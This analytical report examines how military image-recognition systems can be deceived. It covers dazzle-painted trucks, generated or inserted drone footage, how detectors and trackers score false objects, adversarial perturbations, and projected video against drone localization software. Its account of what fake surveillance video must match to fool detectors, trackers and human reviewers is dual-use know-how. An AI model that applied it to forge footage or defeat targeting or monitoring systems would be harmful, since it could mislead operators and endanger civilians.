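Whether the stripes help depends on which part of an attack the software handles. RFE/RL describes a reported sequence in which the Hornet's software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then flies into it without further steering. A Russian blogger said the stripes were meant to confuse the drone in that last phase, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana. Newdick thinks the aim is to avoid detection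 while the software is still searching.

Newdick's reading makes more sense. Once an operator has selected a truck, the drone may only need to follow that patch of the image, and strong contrast could even make it easier to follow. The blogger would be right only if the drone keeps checking that the object is still a truck as it approaches. No public account of the Hornet's guidance is detailed enough to settle this.

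Humphreys says that a person can easily see through the disguise, and Newdick points out that a striped truck is far more conspicuous than a green one, so the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, but RFE/RL notes that drones like the Hornet could let one operator oversee several at once. Such an operator would depend on the software to direct their attention, and might never see a truck that it missed.

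No one has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. The monitoring group Tochnyi geolocated 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article that relays The Telegraph. The stripes appeared only at the end of that month, so the figure can't show whether they work. A useful comparison would need counts of painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads, and of how many of each were hit by drones. Ukraine could also run its detector on footage of striped trucks, and may well have done so, but Brave1 said only that it was adapting and wouldn't discuss specifics. One Russian blogger who wrote about the camouflage thought it unlikely to have any effect on modern algorithms. His doubt carries some weight, since his own side would benefit if the stripes worked.

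### Painting, retraining and painting again

Even if the stripes work, Humphreys expects any particular pattern to stay effective only briefly. Ukrainian drones film the painted trucks, people label the new images, developers retrain the model on thousands of them, and the drones receive the update. The Russians then change the pattern, and the process repeats.

Ukraine is well placed to do its part quickly. Its defence ministry has opened Avengers Labs, a platform for training models on its store of labelled battlefield frames, to Ukrainian defence companies and partner countries, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. Developers may not have to wait for real footage. Newdick notes that they can train recognition software in a digital environment, which suggests that they could render thousands of synthetic images of striped trucks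 to train the detector.

Dazzle paint also becomes less effective as more trucks carry it, because the other side gets more images to train its algorithms on. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it has met enough painted trucks. If the army painted only a few trucks, the pattern might stay unfamiliar for months, but the rest would be unprotected.

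A new pattern needs paint and labour, so it is still cheaper than a new model, which requires data collection, labelling, training and distribution. Moore suggested that programmers could spend huge amounts of time on such problems and gain very little once the next pattern arrives. Developers might avoid this by training on many patterns at once, so that the model learns to rely on shape instead of paint. Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to handle an endless supply of patterns.

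There is little evidence that the cycle has begun. Nobody has shown that Ukraine retrained its detector on stripes or that Russia repainted in response. RFE/RL treats the swirling pattern as a possible sign that the designs are evolving, but Newdick described both patterns on 1 June, only days after the first photographs, so they may just as well have been parallel experiments.

Retraining could also endanger civilians. De Cubber says that military recognition has to stay narrow, and that a model trained on military buses shouldn't extend to school buses. This narrowness is partly why paint might work, since a narrow model will miss odd-looking military vehicles. A model trained to ignore paint would lose one of the cues that separate an army truck from a civilian lorry, and Ukraine's drones hunt on roads that both use. The alternative is to train the model to treat stripes as a sign of the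 enemy. Newdick thinks this could work, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, warns that software trained too aggressively on a pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Newdick's argument is stronger than Marijan's near the front but weaker on a highway 100 kilometres behind it.

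Good dummies probably stay effective for longer than paint. Stripes are distinctive, so a model can learn to recognise them, whereas a careful dummy seen at half a metre per pixel may look identical to the real vehicle. Training the model to reject such dummies would risk teaching it to reject real vehicles too. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more optimistic, stating that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. That may be true of crude decoys, or of drones close enough to see detail. CSIS adds that the models need constant updates from the field as the enemy's methods change.

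### Heat

Paint changes how a truck looks in visible light, but many drones also carry thermal cameras. Marijan says that if Ukrainian drones rely mainly on thermal sensors, dazzle paint offers very little protection, because the engine is as warm as before. Newdick also says the paint offers little protection against infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. Defense Express, as relayed by Vesti.bg, says that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes.

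Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at RUSI, is less categorical. In a comment reproduced in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), he says the outcome depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how the system combines the ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

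If the software reports a truck whenever either the visible-light or the thermal camera finds one, it will detect a striped truck with a warm engine, but it will also report a cold wooden dummy that looks right in visible light. If both cameras must agree, the software will reject the dummy but miss the striped truck, because the visible-light camera doesn't recognise it. An army that used both paint and dummies would therefore deceive an opponent using either of these simple rules, at least until the opponent retrained the visible-light model.

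Thermal cameras don't expose every dummy. Mannequins on a disused pickup should look wrong to one, since they have no body heat and the engine is cold. But a real jet that has been parked overnight also has cold engines, so cold engines alone don't show that a jet is a dummy.

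## How generated video imitates surveillance footage

A wooden decoy jet is cold in the morning, like the real jet parked beside it, because the same night air cooled both. A generated jet is only pixels that a model arranged to look right, with no temperature, size or shadow of its own. How convincing it looks depends on how the model builds the image and how much of the image came from a real camera.

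### From noise to frames

Most current video generators are diffusion models. Meier explains that during training, software adds random noise to real images step by step, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the learned removal repeatedly until it has an image that resembles the training material.

The arithmetic is simple. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DuoWM*, present a model that generates first-person drone footage. In training they blend a real clip *z* with random noise *ε*, in proportions that depend on a noise level *σ* between 0 and 1:

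*blend* = (1 − *σ*)*z* + *σε*

The model must predict the difference *v* = *ε* − *z* from the blend. If it predicted *v* exactly, subtracting *σv* from the blend would recover the original clip in one step. But when the noise is heavy, many clips could have produced the same blend, and the model's best prediction is a blurry average of them. The software therefore removes only a little noise, has the model predict again from the cleaner result, and repeats. The early steps mostly settle the layout of the scene, and the later ones add detail.

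DuoWM generates all 121 frames of a five-second clip together, which helps keep an object, such as a truck, the same from the first frame to the last. The model works on a compressed version of the video, in which each cell represents a block of pixels. This saves a great deal of computation but loses fine detail.

### Steering the result

Without guidance, a diffusion model produces plausible but arbitrary output, and a text prompt narrows the possibilities. *Text2Thermal* (Qazi, Lall and Mukherjee, 2026) explains how this works in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. A separate model converts the prompt into numbers that the generator uses at every step. The software also predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture matches the words more closely. Text works well for specifying what is in a scene but poorly for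 specifying where, since "a truck on a forest road" fits many different pictures.

A model given a starting image continues from an actual place, with its light and colours, but has to invent whatever lies beyond the image's edges.

Outlines, depth maps and similar drawings fix the layout of the picture. Qazi and colleagues use ControlNet, an add-on that attaches a trainable copy of part of the network to the frozen original. The weights connecting the two start at zero, so the add-on begins to affect the picture only as it learns how a drawing should shape it.

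DuoWM estimates the depth of each pixel in the starting image, then calculates where that pixel would appear from each later position on a specified camera path. This produces a rough, incomplete preview of the flight, which the model uses as a guide while it fills the gaps. The model also receives markers showing where the camera should go next.

Camera control is far from exact. Li and colleagues scored how closely the camera in each generated clip followed the commanded turns and directions, giving credit only for errors under 15 degrees. On real drone scenes, DuoWM scored 0.37 out of 1 and the best earlier model 0.35. The team excluded clips from which software could not recover a camera path, which probably raised the scores, although errors in that software may also have lowered them. *Aero-World* (2026), which steers aerial video with motion-sensor recordings, reports that a trade-off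 remains between picture quality and control.

### A whole scene or one object

A generator can make the entire frame or add one object to footage from a real camera. This difference matters more for deception than the choice of model.

Almost nothing in a wholly generated scene comes from a real place. Even when the scene begins with a real photograph, it matches the real place less as the camera moves away from what the photograph showed. The hills, roads and roofs may all look natural and still match no place on the map.

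Object insertion keeps the place, weather, light and camera movement of real footage and generates only the object and its effects on its surroundings. *WorldUAV* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a large scale to produce training data for software that detects drones. A language model examined each real clip and planned where a drone should fly and how large it should look. A video model then generated the drone within a limited part of the frame, which was pasted back into the original clip. In one published example the drone becomes sharper as it nears the camera, and in another a pillar partly hides it as it passes behind.

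Those examples are successes, because the pipeline discarded clips in which the drone was unrecognisable or changed identity. A less selective measure is how well the generated images train a detector. One detector that Liu and colleagues trained only on those images found 71% of the drones in a set of real photographs, compared with 90% when they trained it on real images. Precision was about 95% in both cases. The lower detection rate suggests that the generated drones cover less of the variety of real ones, though that may reflect the choice of drone models and scenes as much as any flaw in the images.

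A drone is also easier to insert than a truck because it usually hangs in the air and touches nothing. A truck has to press into mud, cast a shadow on the roadside and disappear behind the right trees. The WorldUAV results don't show how well the method would handle a ground vehicle.

*Controllable Video Object Insertion via Multi-View Priors* (2026) found that tools for inserting objects into existing footage can change the background outside the edited area if they lack explicit control over that area. Confining generation to a box preserved the background better, but the object's depth and anything passing in front of it still had to fit the scene.

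### What a real camera records

Surveillance footage shows the effects of the place, the sensor and the aircraft, and a video generator has to reproduce those effects without having any of them.

Anyone who knows the camera's altitude and lens can calculate an object's real size from its length in pixels. At the earlier example's half a metre per pixel, a truck drawn 24 pixels long instead of 16 would be 12 metres long instead of 8. Liu and colleagues' planner chooses object sizes from the layout of the scene. They compared average sizes with those in real footage, but not the sizes of individual objects at known distances, so their results don't show whether the method would pass this check.

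Small objects may vanish from generated video. *MotionScape* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests five video models on drone footage and shows a small object gradually losing its shape and disappearing. The models' compressed representation of video is probably part of the reason. If each cell represents an 8-by-8-pixel block, a 16-by-5-pixel truck occupies about two cells, and a slight error in them can erase it. Military reconnaissance depends on detecting objects of this size.

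Parallax is the apparent shift of near objects against far ones as the camera moves. If a camera looks straight down from 100 metres, the roof of a 20-metre building is 80 metres away, so it moves across the picture 1.25 times as fast as the ground. A generator relies on learned patterns of how buildings usually change from frame to frame, not on the geometry of an actual building, so it can get this shift wrong. Guo and colleagues show a clip in which one building shifts as the camera movement requires while its neighbour moves very differently. In another clip, a building bends as the view rotates.

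The test used 228 clips of real footage, mostly filmed from the front of small drones. The models had to continue each clip for two and a half seconds, given one or more frames and a description. On a common measure of structural similarity to the real continuation, where 1 means identical, they scored 0.70 to 0.77 for the slowest clips and 0.42 to 0.46 for the fastest. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a fast drone soon films things that weren't in the starting frames, and a model that invents a different but believable street scores lower. The warped buildings are better evidence of a real weakness.

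Footage from an observation drone circling slowly at altitude is easier to imitate than these racing flights. From 500 metres, the roof of the same building appears to move only about 4% faster than the ground, so a parallax error would be much harder to see. However, targets also look smaller from that height.

Shadows depend on the sun's position, and therefore on the date, time and place. In a fully generated scene, they only have to agree with one another and with the claimed time, but the shadow of a truck inserted into real footage has to match the shadows the camera recorded. *InsertAnywhere* (2025) introduced a test of 200 clips that vary in lighting and in the objects that block the view, and used it to compare commercial and open tools. Its scores measure whether the inserted object keeps its identity, how good the picture looks and whether the object stays consistent from different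 viewpoints. A truck whose shadow fell on the wrong side could still score well, so the test doesn't show how reliably these tools get shadows right. MotionScape doesn't measure shadows either.

Thermal footage is the clearest gap. Qazi and colleagues point out that a parked car and one that has just been driven look identical in visible light but entirely different to a thermal camera. The signal from a surface is roughly

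*signal* ≈ *e* × *B*(*T*) + (1 − *e*) × *surroundings*

where *e* is how readily the material radiates heat, *B*(*T*) is the radiation of an ideal emitter at temperature *T*, and the last term is radiation that the surface reflects from around it. An ordinary photograph records neither *e* nor *T*, so many different thermal images fit the same photograph, and a model that converts one into the other has to guess.

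One method for generating thermal images states the missing facts in the prompt, including the material, the weather, the time of day and whether each object is giving off heat. This works better than guessing them. The generated images are closer in overall statistics to two real thermal collections than images from earlier thermal methods are. But the prompt describes heat in words, not degrees, and the system makes still images. A video of a column of trucks would have to keep the same engines and tyres warm from one frame to the next while the road behind them cooled.

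Other work on infrared reports similar limits. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) attributes them to a shortage of training images and notes that earlier adaptations of visible-light models achieved limited physical realism. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) used generated backgrounds that generally looked like infrared but sometimes showed heat in the wrong places or contained pixels that belonged in an ordinary photograph. It gave the drones in those scenes a random brightness, which was sensible for training a detector on varied examples but doesn't show how hot a drone should look.

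Sensor noise is the grain that a camera adds to every frame. Some of it is random, and some is specific to the individual camera, such as a faulty pixel that stays at the same point in the frame while the landscape moves beneath it. Some scenes in that infrared dataset had random grain added afterwards. This imitates cameras in general but would not reproduce the marks of the particular camera that supposedly took the footage. None of the studies discussed here tested for those marks.

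Compression partly helps the deceiver, because a poor video link blurs the fine detail where many flaws in generated video appear, but it also leaves traces. In their review of how faked media are made, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) explain that blending and a final round of compression often hide the obvious signs of an edit. The same operations may leave abnormal compression patterns or subtle mismatches between the altered region and its background. A wholly generated clip has no real background to mismatch, but it also lacks the compression history of a file that a drone compressed on board.

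Surveillance frames come with a record of time, position and lens direction, which these video models don't generate. Inserting a false truck into real footage leaves a record that still fits the background, but the truck's position, worked out from that record, also has to move along the road at a reasonable speed. If the whole scene is generated, somebody has to write a matching record, and DuoWM's scores show how far a generated camera can stray from its instructions. Those scores also ignore distance, so the camera could turn and travel in the right directions at entirely the wrong speed without affecting them.

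The generated footage would also have to match the place the camera films. Genie 3, an interactive model that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can start from real locations in the United States, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. But Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* acknowledges that the model cannot simulate real places with perfect accuracy.

### A clip can wait and a pilot cannot

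Slow generation does not matter for a clip planted in an archive, because its maker has time to generate many versions and keep the best. *FlightDiffusion* (2025), which turns one image from a drone's camera into a short flight video, took 20 to 60 seconds per clip. WorldUAV needed about 15 seconds of processing for each frame, while a camera delivers 25 frames every second.

When generated video replaces a pilot's live feed, the view to the left has to appear as soon as the pilot turns the camera left. That view can't be prepared in advance because nobody knows which way the pilot will turn. The generator therefore has to produce frames in order, each following from the ones before, instead of working on the whole clip together.

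*AlayaWorld* (2026), which describes an interactive video model, distinguishes the time it takes to produce a frame, which depends on computing power, from the time before a user's command shows in the picture. A system can produce frames quickly but respond slowly, for example if it generates video in long chunks and a new command has to wait for the next one. Distance adds further delay, because each button press has to travel to a remote computing cluster and come back as a frame, as a Genie 3 researcher explains in the heise online interview. That would matter to front-line pilots, many of whom still fly on analogue video because it arrives faster.

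According to *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026), errors also build up because the model bases each frame on earlier ones, including their mistakes. Textures smear, shapes warp, and the scene gradually becomes implausible. AlayaWorld's training counters this by using deliberately damaged earlier frames, so that the model learns to correct its own errors instead of continuing them.

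Generated video must also stay consistent when the camera returns to an earlier view, because a pilot who looks away from a barn and back again expects to see the same barn. *L3G-World* (2026) stores a compact three-dimensional model of areas the camera has already covered and uses it when the view returns. The system runs at 9 frames per second on one high-end data-centre processor, which its developers call real time.

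A system that generates nine frames per second may not show events in real time, as a pilot needs. *RAR* (2026) gives the speed of the generated world as the number of frames the system produces each second divided by the number of frames that make up one second in that world. If each frame stands for a 24th of a second and the system produces nine a second, the world runs at 9/24, or about 38%, of its proper speed. Trucks would move too slowly, and the ground would pass too slowly for the speed in the drone's flight data.

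### What interactive models could do in 2026

These problems eased quickly during the year. AlayaWorld uses four noise-removal steps for each chunk of video, down from about 30, and its full technical report, *AlayaWorld* (2026), gives an output of 24 frames per second at up to 720 lines. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* claims 60 frames per second at the same resolution, with no loss of quality over more than an hour.

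That claim, from July, contrasts with a survey published a month earlier. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) reported that existing methods could sustain minutes of interaction, but that reaching hours was difficult and long runs often suffered from drift and disappearing objects. The newer system may well be an improvement. But the hour-long result comes from the developers' own test, which concerns picture quality. A model could produce sharp footage for an hour and still fail to keep a barn in the same place.

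Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026. Users can change the weather, adjust the camera angle or add people and objects while the scene runs, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that details can still drift in longer simulations and that only trusted testers had access at first. When the company opened Genie 3 to some American subscribers in January, sessions lasted at most 60 seconds and characters sometimes responded slowly, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers*.

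Two minutes could cover the last part of an attack flight, which makes live substitution more conceivable than it was a year earlier. But these systems receive the user's commands directly. Someone replacing an enemy drone's video would have to learn the pilot's steering some other way, within milliseconds, while imitating a particular stretch of ground. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a generated view that responds to the controls of a real drone in flight, and Li and colleagues leave even connecting DuoWM to automatic flight software to future work.

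Inserting an object into a live picture would avoid the steering problem, because the real view already turns with the camera. However, the insertion tools described above process recorded clips.

Nobody turns a fixed camera, so an owner who wanted to mislead an intruder on a tapped street camera could use a clip made in advance, and the speed of the generator would hardly matter. The deception would be hard to sustain, because an intruder may watch for days. Over that time the shadows have to follow the sun, the weather has to match the forecast, and the neighbour's car has to leave and come back.

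## How detection and tracking software responds to false imagery

Most detectors process each frame separately and carry nothing over to the next. A detector would therefore keep marking a neighbour's car on a tapped street camera every day, while a person watching for a week might notice that the car never left. Trackers compare frames, so to deceive both, a false object has to resemble a real one in single frames, and keep its shape and move plausibly from frame to frame.

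The public evidence on whether generated objects can deceive detection and tracking software comes from laboratories. Most of it comes from researchers who were trying to get cheap training images or grade video generators, not study deception.

### Scoring a region

A detector passes each frame through many layers of learned filters. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to combinations of these, such as a dark rectangle with wheels along its lower edge. The detector then outputs a box for each of many candidate regions, with a score for every class it was trained to recognise. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so many detectors keep the one with the highest score and delete those that overlap it heavily.

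The pixels around an object can also affect its score. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, describes a training method that joins parts of several images, partly to break accidental links between objects and their backgrounds. A model that has learned such links may score a truck lower on a beach than on a road. A truck inserted into real footage of a road already has a suitable background.

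Testers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and usually count a detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5. This standard is harder to meet for small objects. If the box around a truck measuring 16 by 5 pixels is two pixels too low, the shared area is 48 pixels and the total is 112, which gives 0.43 and counts as a miss. The same two-pixel error on a truck ten times as long and as tall gives 0.92.

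Testers then lower the score threshold step by step, and average precision summarises the resulting trade-off between recall and precision in one number. The mean of average precision over all classes, under the 0.5 rule, is called mAP50 and runs from 0 to 100. It is the most common figure in this research. Because a fielded system's output depends on a chosen threshold and mAP50 does not, a high mAP50 doesn't measure how many false trucks would reach a duty officer.

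### Several frames in a row

Trackers commonly wait for a few matching boxes before accepting a new path. Suppose a tracker requires matching boxes in three consecutive frames. If random error puts a false box on a particular patch of ground in one frame out of 20, and the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 1 in 8,000. If the detector instead marks a generated truck in 70% of frames, the chance for any given three frames is 34%, but the chance of at least one run of three in one second of video (25 frames) is over 99%.

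Real errors aren't independent, because a bush that looks like a truck in one frame usually looks like one in the next, and a fault that hides a generated truck may also last. Even so, the example shows that a deceiver doesn't need a perfect object in every frame. Gaps in detection matter more after the path has started. If the tracker has dropped the path by the time the truck reappears, it may treat the truck as a new vehicle, which researchers call an identity switch.

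Movement is a stricter test. At 25 frames per second, a truck travelling at 36 kilometres per hour moves 0.4 metres between frames, which is less than one pixel at half a metre per pixel. A generated truck that jumped forward 8 metres, its own length, in one frame would appear to be moving at 720 kilometres per hour, and a tracker would probably start a second path rather than connect the two boxes. Because the camera is also moving, the software first has to subtract the apparent motion of the ground, and errors in that step can hide small jumps.

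Generated video is prone to these faults. A tracker would have lost the small objects that dissolved in MotionScape's drone footage. *ZYT-World* (2026), on a model that generates video from a car's seven cameras for driving simulation, reports malformed small objects and smeared highlights late in long runs of an earlier training stage. Comparing generated frames with real ones during training reduced these faults. *Seeing Clearly, Forgetting Deeply* (2025) uses tracking software to measure how long important objects stay in a generated driving scene, and counts those that vanish earlier or stay longer than they did in the real one.

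The WorldUAV project had to filter out such faults, so Liu and colleagues kept a clip only if a language model recognised the drone in at least 16 of 20 sampled frames and found no sudden jumps or severe flicker. Someone generating a live feed could not remove faulty footage after sending it.

Liu and colleagues also tested tracking, though on real footage of drone swarms. The tracker made 111 identity switches when its boxes came from a detector trained on generated drones, compared with 155 when the detector was trained on real photographs. Overall tracking accuracy hardly changed, at 34.8 against 34.3. The generated training set was about 37 times larger, which may explain some of the improvement. The experiment shows that training on generated clips can make a detector's boxes steadier, but it doesn't show how a tracker responds to a generated drone.

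### Ordinary detectors on generated pictures

The most relevant experiments apply a detector trained on real images to generated ones. Developers of image generators do this routinely because it is an easy way to check that a requested object appeared in the requested place.

Aerial images are the closest match to military reconnaissance. In *RSGen*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) tuned detectors to two standard collections of aerial and satellite photographs, then ran them on pictures from several generators. The detectors scored between 53 and 75 on mAP50, which means they accepted many generated ships, vehicles and aircraft as real. The score drops when a generator draws a good ship in the wrong place, so it probably understates how often the detectors would have accepted the object. Measuring deception also requires comparing these scores with scores on real pictures, because a detector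 that scores 75 on generated pictures might score 80 or 60 on real ones.

*Envisioning Beyond the Few* (2026) scored generated aerial images with both Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and YOLOv8, which does both in one pass. The paper's proposed method beat its rivals under both detectors. A generated object that scores well with two differently built detectors is less likely to owe its score to a quirk of one of them, which matters to a deceiver who doesn't know which detector the enemy uses.

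*ZYT-World* generated continuations of 249 real driving scenes and ran the same detector on the generated video and the matching real video. It measured agreement between the two sets of detected boxes with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 if the sets match. The slow, high-quality versions of the generator scored 0.71 and 0.73, while versions that ran 16 to 40 times faster scored 0.57 to 0.58.

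Some of the disagreement arose because the model drew a different scene, perhaps with a car in another lane, and not because the detector failed to recognise a car. Two of the three fast versions scored slightly better than the slow model on a common measure of how closely generated frames resemble real ones overall, but their agreement with the real scene was much lower, which supports this reading. They seem to have produced convincing streets containing the wrong vehicles. This would be a serious fault in a live feed that has to match a real place, but a minor one in a clip of an invented convoy. The developers ran the test on close-range road clips that they selected themselves.

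It also suggests that detectors are poor at assessing motion. Across successive versions of the model during training, a measure of how naturally points moved varied by about 16%, while detector agreement varied by about 1%. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but there is no reason to expect a frame-by-frame detector to respond to unnatural motion.

General benchmarks for video generators are less relevant to deceiving detectors than benchmarks for driving video. *DriveCtrl* (2026) describes VBench, one of the best-known general benchmarks, as rating fidelity, motion and consistency, which are closer to what a viewer cares about than to what affects a detector. Among the driving benchmarks, *WorldLens* (2025) cuts out each generated vehicle and pedestrian and records how confident a trained classifier is that it looks real. *MoVieDrive* (2025) runs a detector that estimates objects'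 positions in three dimensions, and reports a score of 22.7 out of 100 for its best system. That score is weak evidence about deception without the same detector's score on real footage. Developers who use these benchmarks already treat acceptance by recognition software as a sign of quality, so generators may get better at fooling detectors without anyone intending it.

WorldUAV also provides incidental evidence of this kind. Liu and colleagues kept only frames in which a trained detector's box overlapped the drone's planned position by more than 0.75, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.5. The 6,878 clips contain at most about 860,000 frames, and the dataset has 205,778 images. If this was the only filter on frames, at least 24% passed. The rejected frames may include many drones that the detector found but boxed loosely. Liu and colleagues had also already discarded the worst clips,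 so the figure can't serve as a general detection rate.

### Training on generated pictures

Evidence also comes from the reverse test, in which a detector is trained on generated vehicles and then shown real ones. If it finds them, the generated vehicles must share some of the features that define the class.

Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested this with military vehicles in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*. They collected 959 photographs from the web, covering 15 vehicle types that included the Leopard and T-90 tanks, the BTR-80 troop carrier and two kinds of truck. They set aside 449 photographs as a test set and used either 8 or 24 real photographs of each type for training.

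An ordinary image generator can't reliably depict the right vehicle model. The team therefore adapted a separate copy of the generator to each type, using the same 8 or 24 photographs, and produced 150 images per type. They trained a detector on different mixtures of images and tested it on the real photographs. For comparison, they added conventional renderings of 3D models. The table gives the average mAP50 over three runs.

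| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| 3D renderings only | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Adding generated images raised the score by 8 points when real photographs were very scarce, and by about 3 when there were more. The generated images helped without any new real photographs, probably by adding variety in settings and lighting. When the team also guided the generator with outlines from the 3D models, the mixture of real and generated images scored 76.0 and 88.2.

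The generated images were much weaker by themselves. Without the outlines, a detector trained on 2,250 of them scored 57.7 at best, less than one trained on 120 real photographs. Still, 57.7 is a respectable score across 15 similar types, since the detector had to tell a Leopard from an Abrams without training on a real photograph of either.

One step in the preparation is more relevant to deception than the headline results. The team needed a box around each generated vehicle, so they ran GroundingDINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a written description, with the words "military vehicle". On inspection, the boxes fitted well, so GroundingDINO had located nonexistent vehicles without being adapted to these images. But the team always kept its best box, however low the score, so this doesn't show that the vehicles would have passed a score threshold used in practice.

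The test photographs were also very different from drone footage of a forest road, since most showed vehicles close up. Fokkinga and colleagues warn that imperfect blending between vehicle and background could matter more for small or distant targets. Distance might also help the deceiver by blurring such faults, and the study can't show which effect is stronger.

WorldUAV gives a similar result on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues trained six detectors and tested them on real photographs of drones. The detectors scored between 75.8 and 81.0 when trained only on generated images, between 89.6 and 94.6 when trained on real photographs, and between 95.3 and 96.6 when trained on both. The same six scored between 63.9 and 76.8 when trained on SynDroneVision, a large set of images rendered with a game engine. Inserting generated drones into real footage evidently produced better training data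 than rendering the whole scene did.

### The gap between synthetic and real

Detectors trained on synthetic images usually do worse on real ones, and researchers call the difference the synthetic-to-real gap. Hofmeijer and colleagues attribute it to differences in the objects, weather, light, sensor, background clutter and the way scenes fit together. Synthetic images also tend to vary less in fine texture. Several studies in their review found that more variety in the training images narrowed the gap more than greater realism did.

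Some of the gap comes from differences between image collections rather than from images being synthetic. One of the detectors that Liu and colleagues trained on real photographs scored 93.7 on test photographs from the same collection, but only 77.3 on UAV-Eagle, a separate set of 510 images showing a different quadcopter against cluttered backgrounds. The same detector trained on generated drones scored 78.4 on the first collection and 79.5 on UAV-Eagle. On a third collection, the version trained on real photographs was slightly ahead again, at 49.3 to 46.8. Moving from one set of real photographs to another can therefore lower a detector's score as much as moving from generated images to real ones.

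Generated tanks that make poor training data may still deceive a detector, so the gap does not necessarily protect an army against them. Training is harder than deception because a training set must cover the tanks a detector will have to recognise, in mud, snow and shadow and from every side. A deceiver needs only one tank that falls within what the model has learned, and can discard the failures. A set of near-identical generated tanks would be almost useless for training, yet a detector might give each of them a high score.

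The aerial study by Hou and colleagues is consistent with this. With one combination of generator and improvements, the detector tuned to aerial photographs scored 67.5 on generated pictures. Another detector trained only on such pictures scored 33.2 on real photographs, against 54.9 when half of its training images were real. The two tests used different software, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that it is easier to generate objects that a detector mistakes for real ones than objects that can train a detector to find real ones.

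The gap between real and generated images still offers some protection. If generated images lack texture that real ones have, a detector that relies on that texture will score them lower. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a finding that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers. The early filters, which respond to edges and simple patterns, apparently work much the same way on both kinds of image. If so, a model's resistance to fakes would have to come mostly from how it combines these patterns into whole objects.

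Armies may also weaken this protection themselves by training detectors on synthetic images, which can contain artefacts that a model learns as features of the vehicle. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a small number of real images helps because it corrects such shortcuts. A detector trained partly on generated trucks might still score later generated trucks higher, especially if they came from the same generator. This is an inference, and none of these studies measured the effect. It would be a problem for any army that uses generated images to prepare its detectors for decoys or unusual paint.

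### Plausible pictures and computed errors

A generated truck misleads a detector because it looks like a truck, and a person who saw the clip would probably make the same mistake. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change to an image, computed to make a particular model fail. A person looking at the altered image may see an empty field where the detector reports a tank, or a tank that the detector misses.

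Attack software calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the model's error, then shifts every pixel in the direction that increases it. Suppose a model multiplied each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and added the results to get a score. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by one brightness level would move the score by about 0.1, because most of the changes would cancel out. Raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights by the same amount would move it by 10. Real detectors are more complicated, but many tiny changes can add up in them in a similar way.

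Making a small perturbation that misleads the software requires access to the model or a good enough copy of it. The perturbation also has to survive compression on board a drone, which removes the kind of fine detail it consists of. Plausible false content, such as a realistic truck, requires no knowledge of the model and should survive compression better because it doesn't depend on exact pixel values. It is also more dangerous where a person reviews the clip, since the reviewer sees a truck too. A perturbation is mainly a threat where nobody reviews the footage, or where it makes the software miss a real vehicle and so never show it to a reviewer.

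The striped Russian trucks fit neither description, and there is no public sign that anyone computed the patterns against a particular detector.

Developers also use perturbations for defence. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe work by Zhang and Zhu in which an image classifier trained on perturbed images relied more on shape and less on texture, and became more robust to unfamiliar images. This training might not help against a generated truck, because the truck's shape may be correct.

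Laboratory tests on cars have shown that plausible false imagery can deceive software through a physical camera. *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones* (Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Nassi and colleagues in which projected images of objects caused driver-assistance systems to respond wrongly. The software had no basis for distinguishing the projections from real objects.

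### The Phantom Path experiment

Ebine and colleagues, most of them at Waseda University in Tokyo, used projected video to try to mislead the software that a drone uses to estimate its own position. They targeted ORB-SLAM3, a widely used open-source program for places without satellite navigation. It picks out high-contrast corners in each frame, matches them with the same corners in the next frame, and calculates how the camera must have moved. If everything in view slides downwards, the program calculates that the camera has risen.

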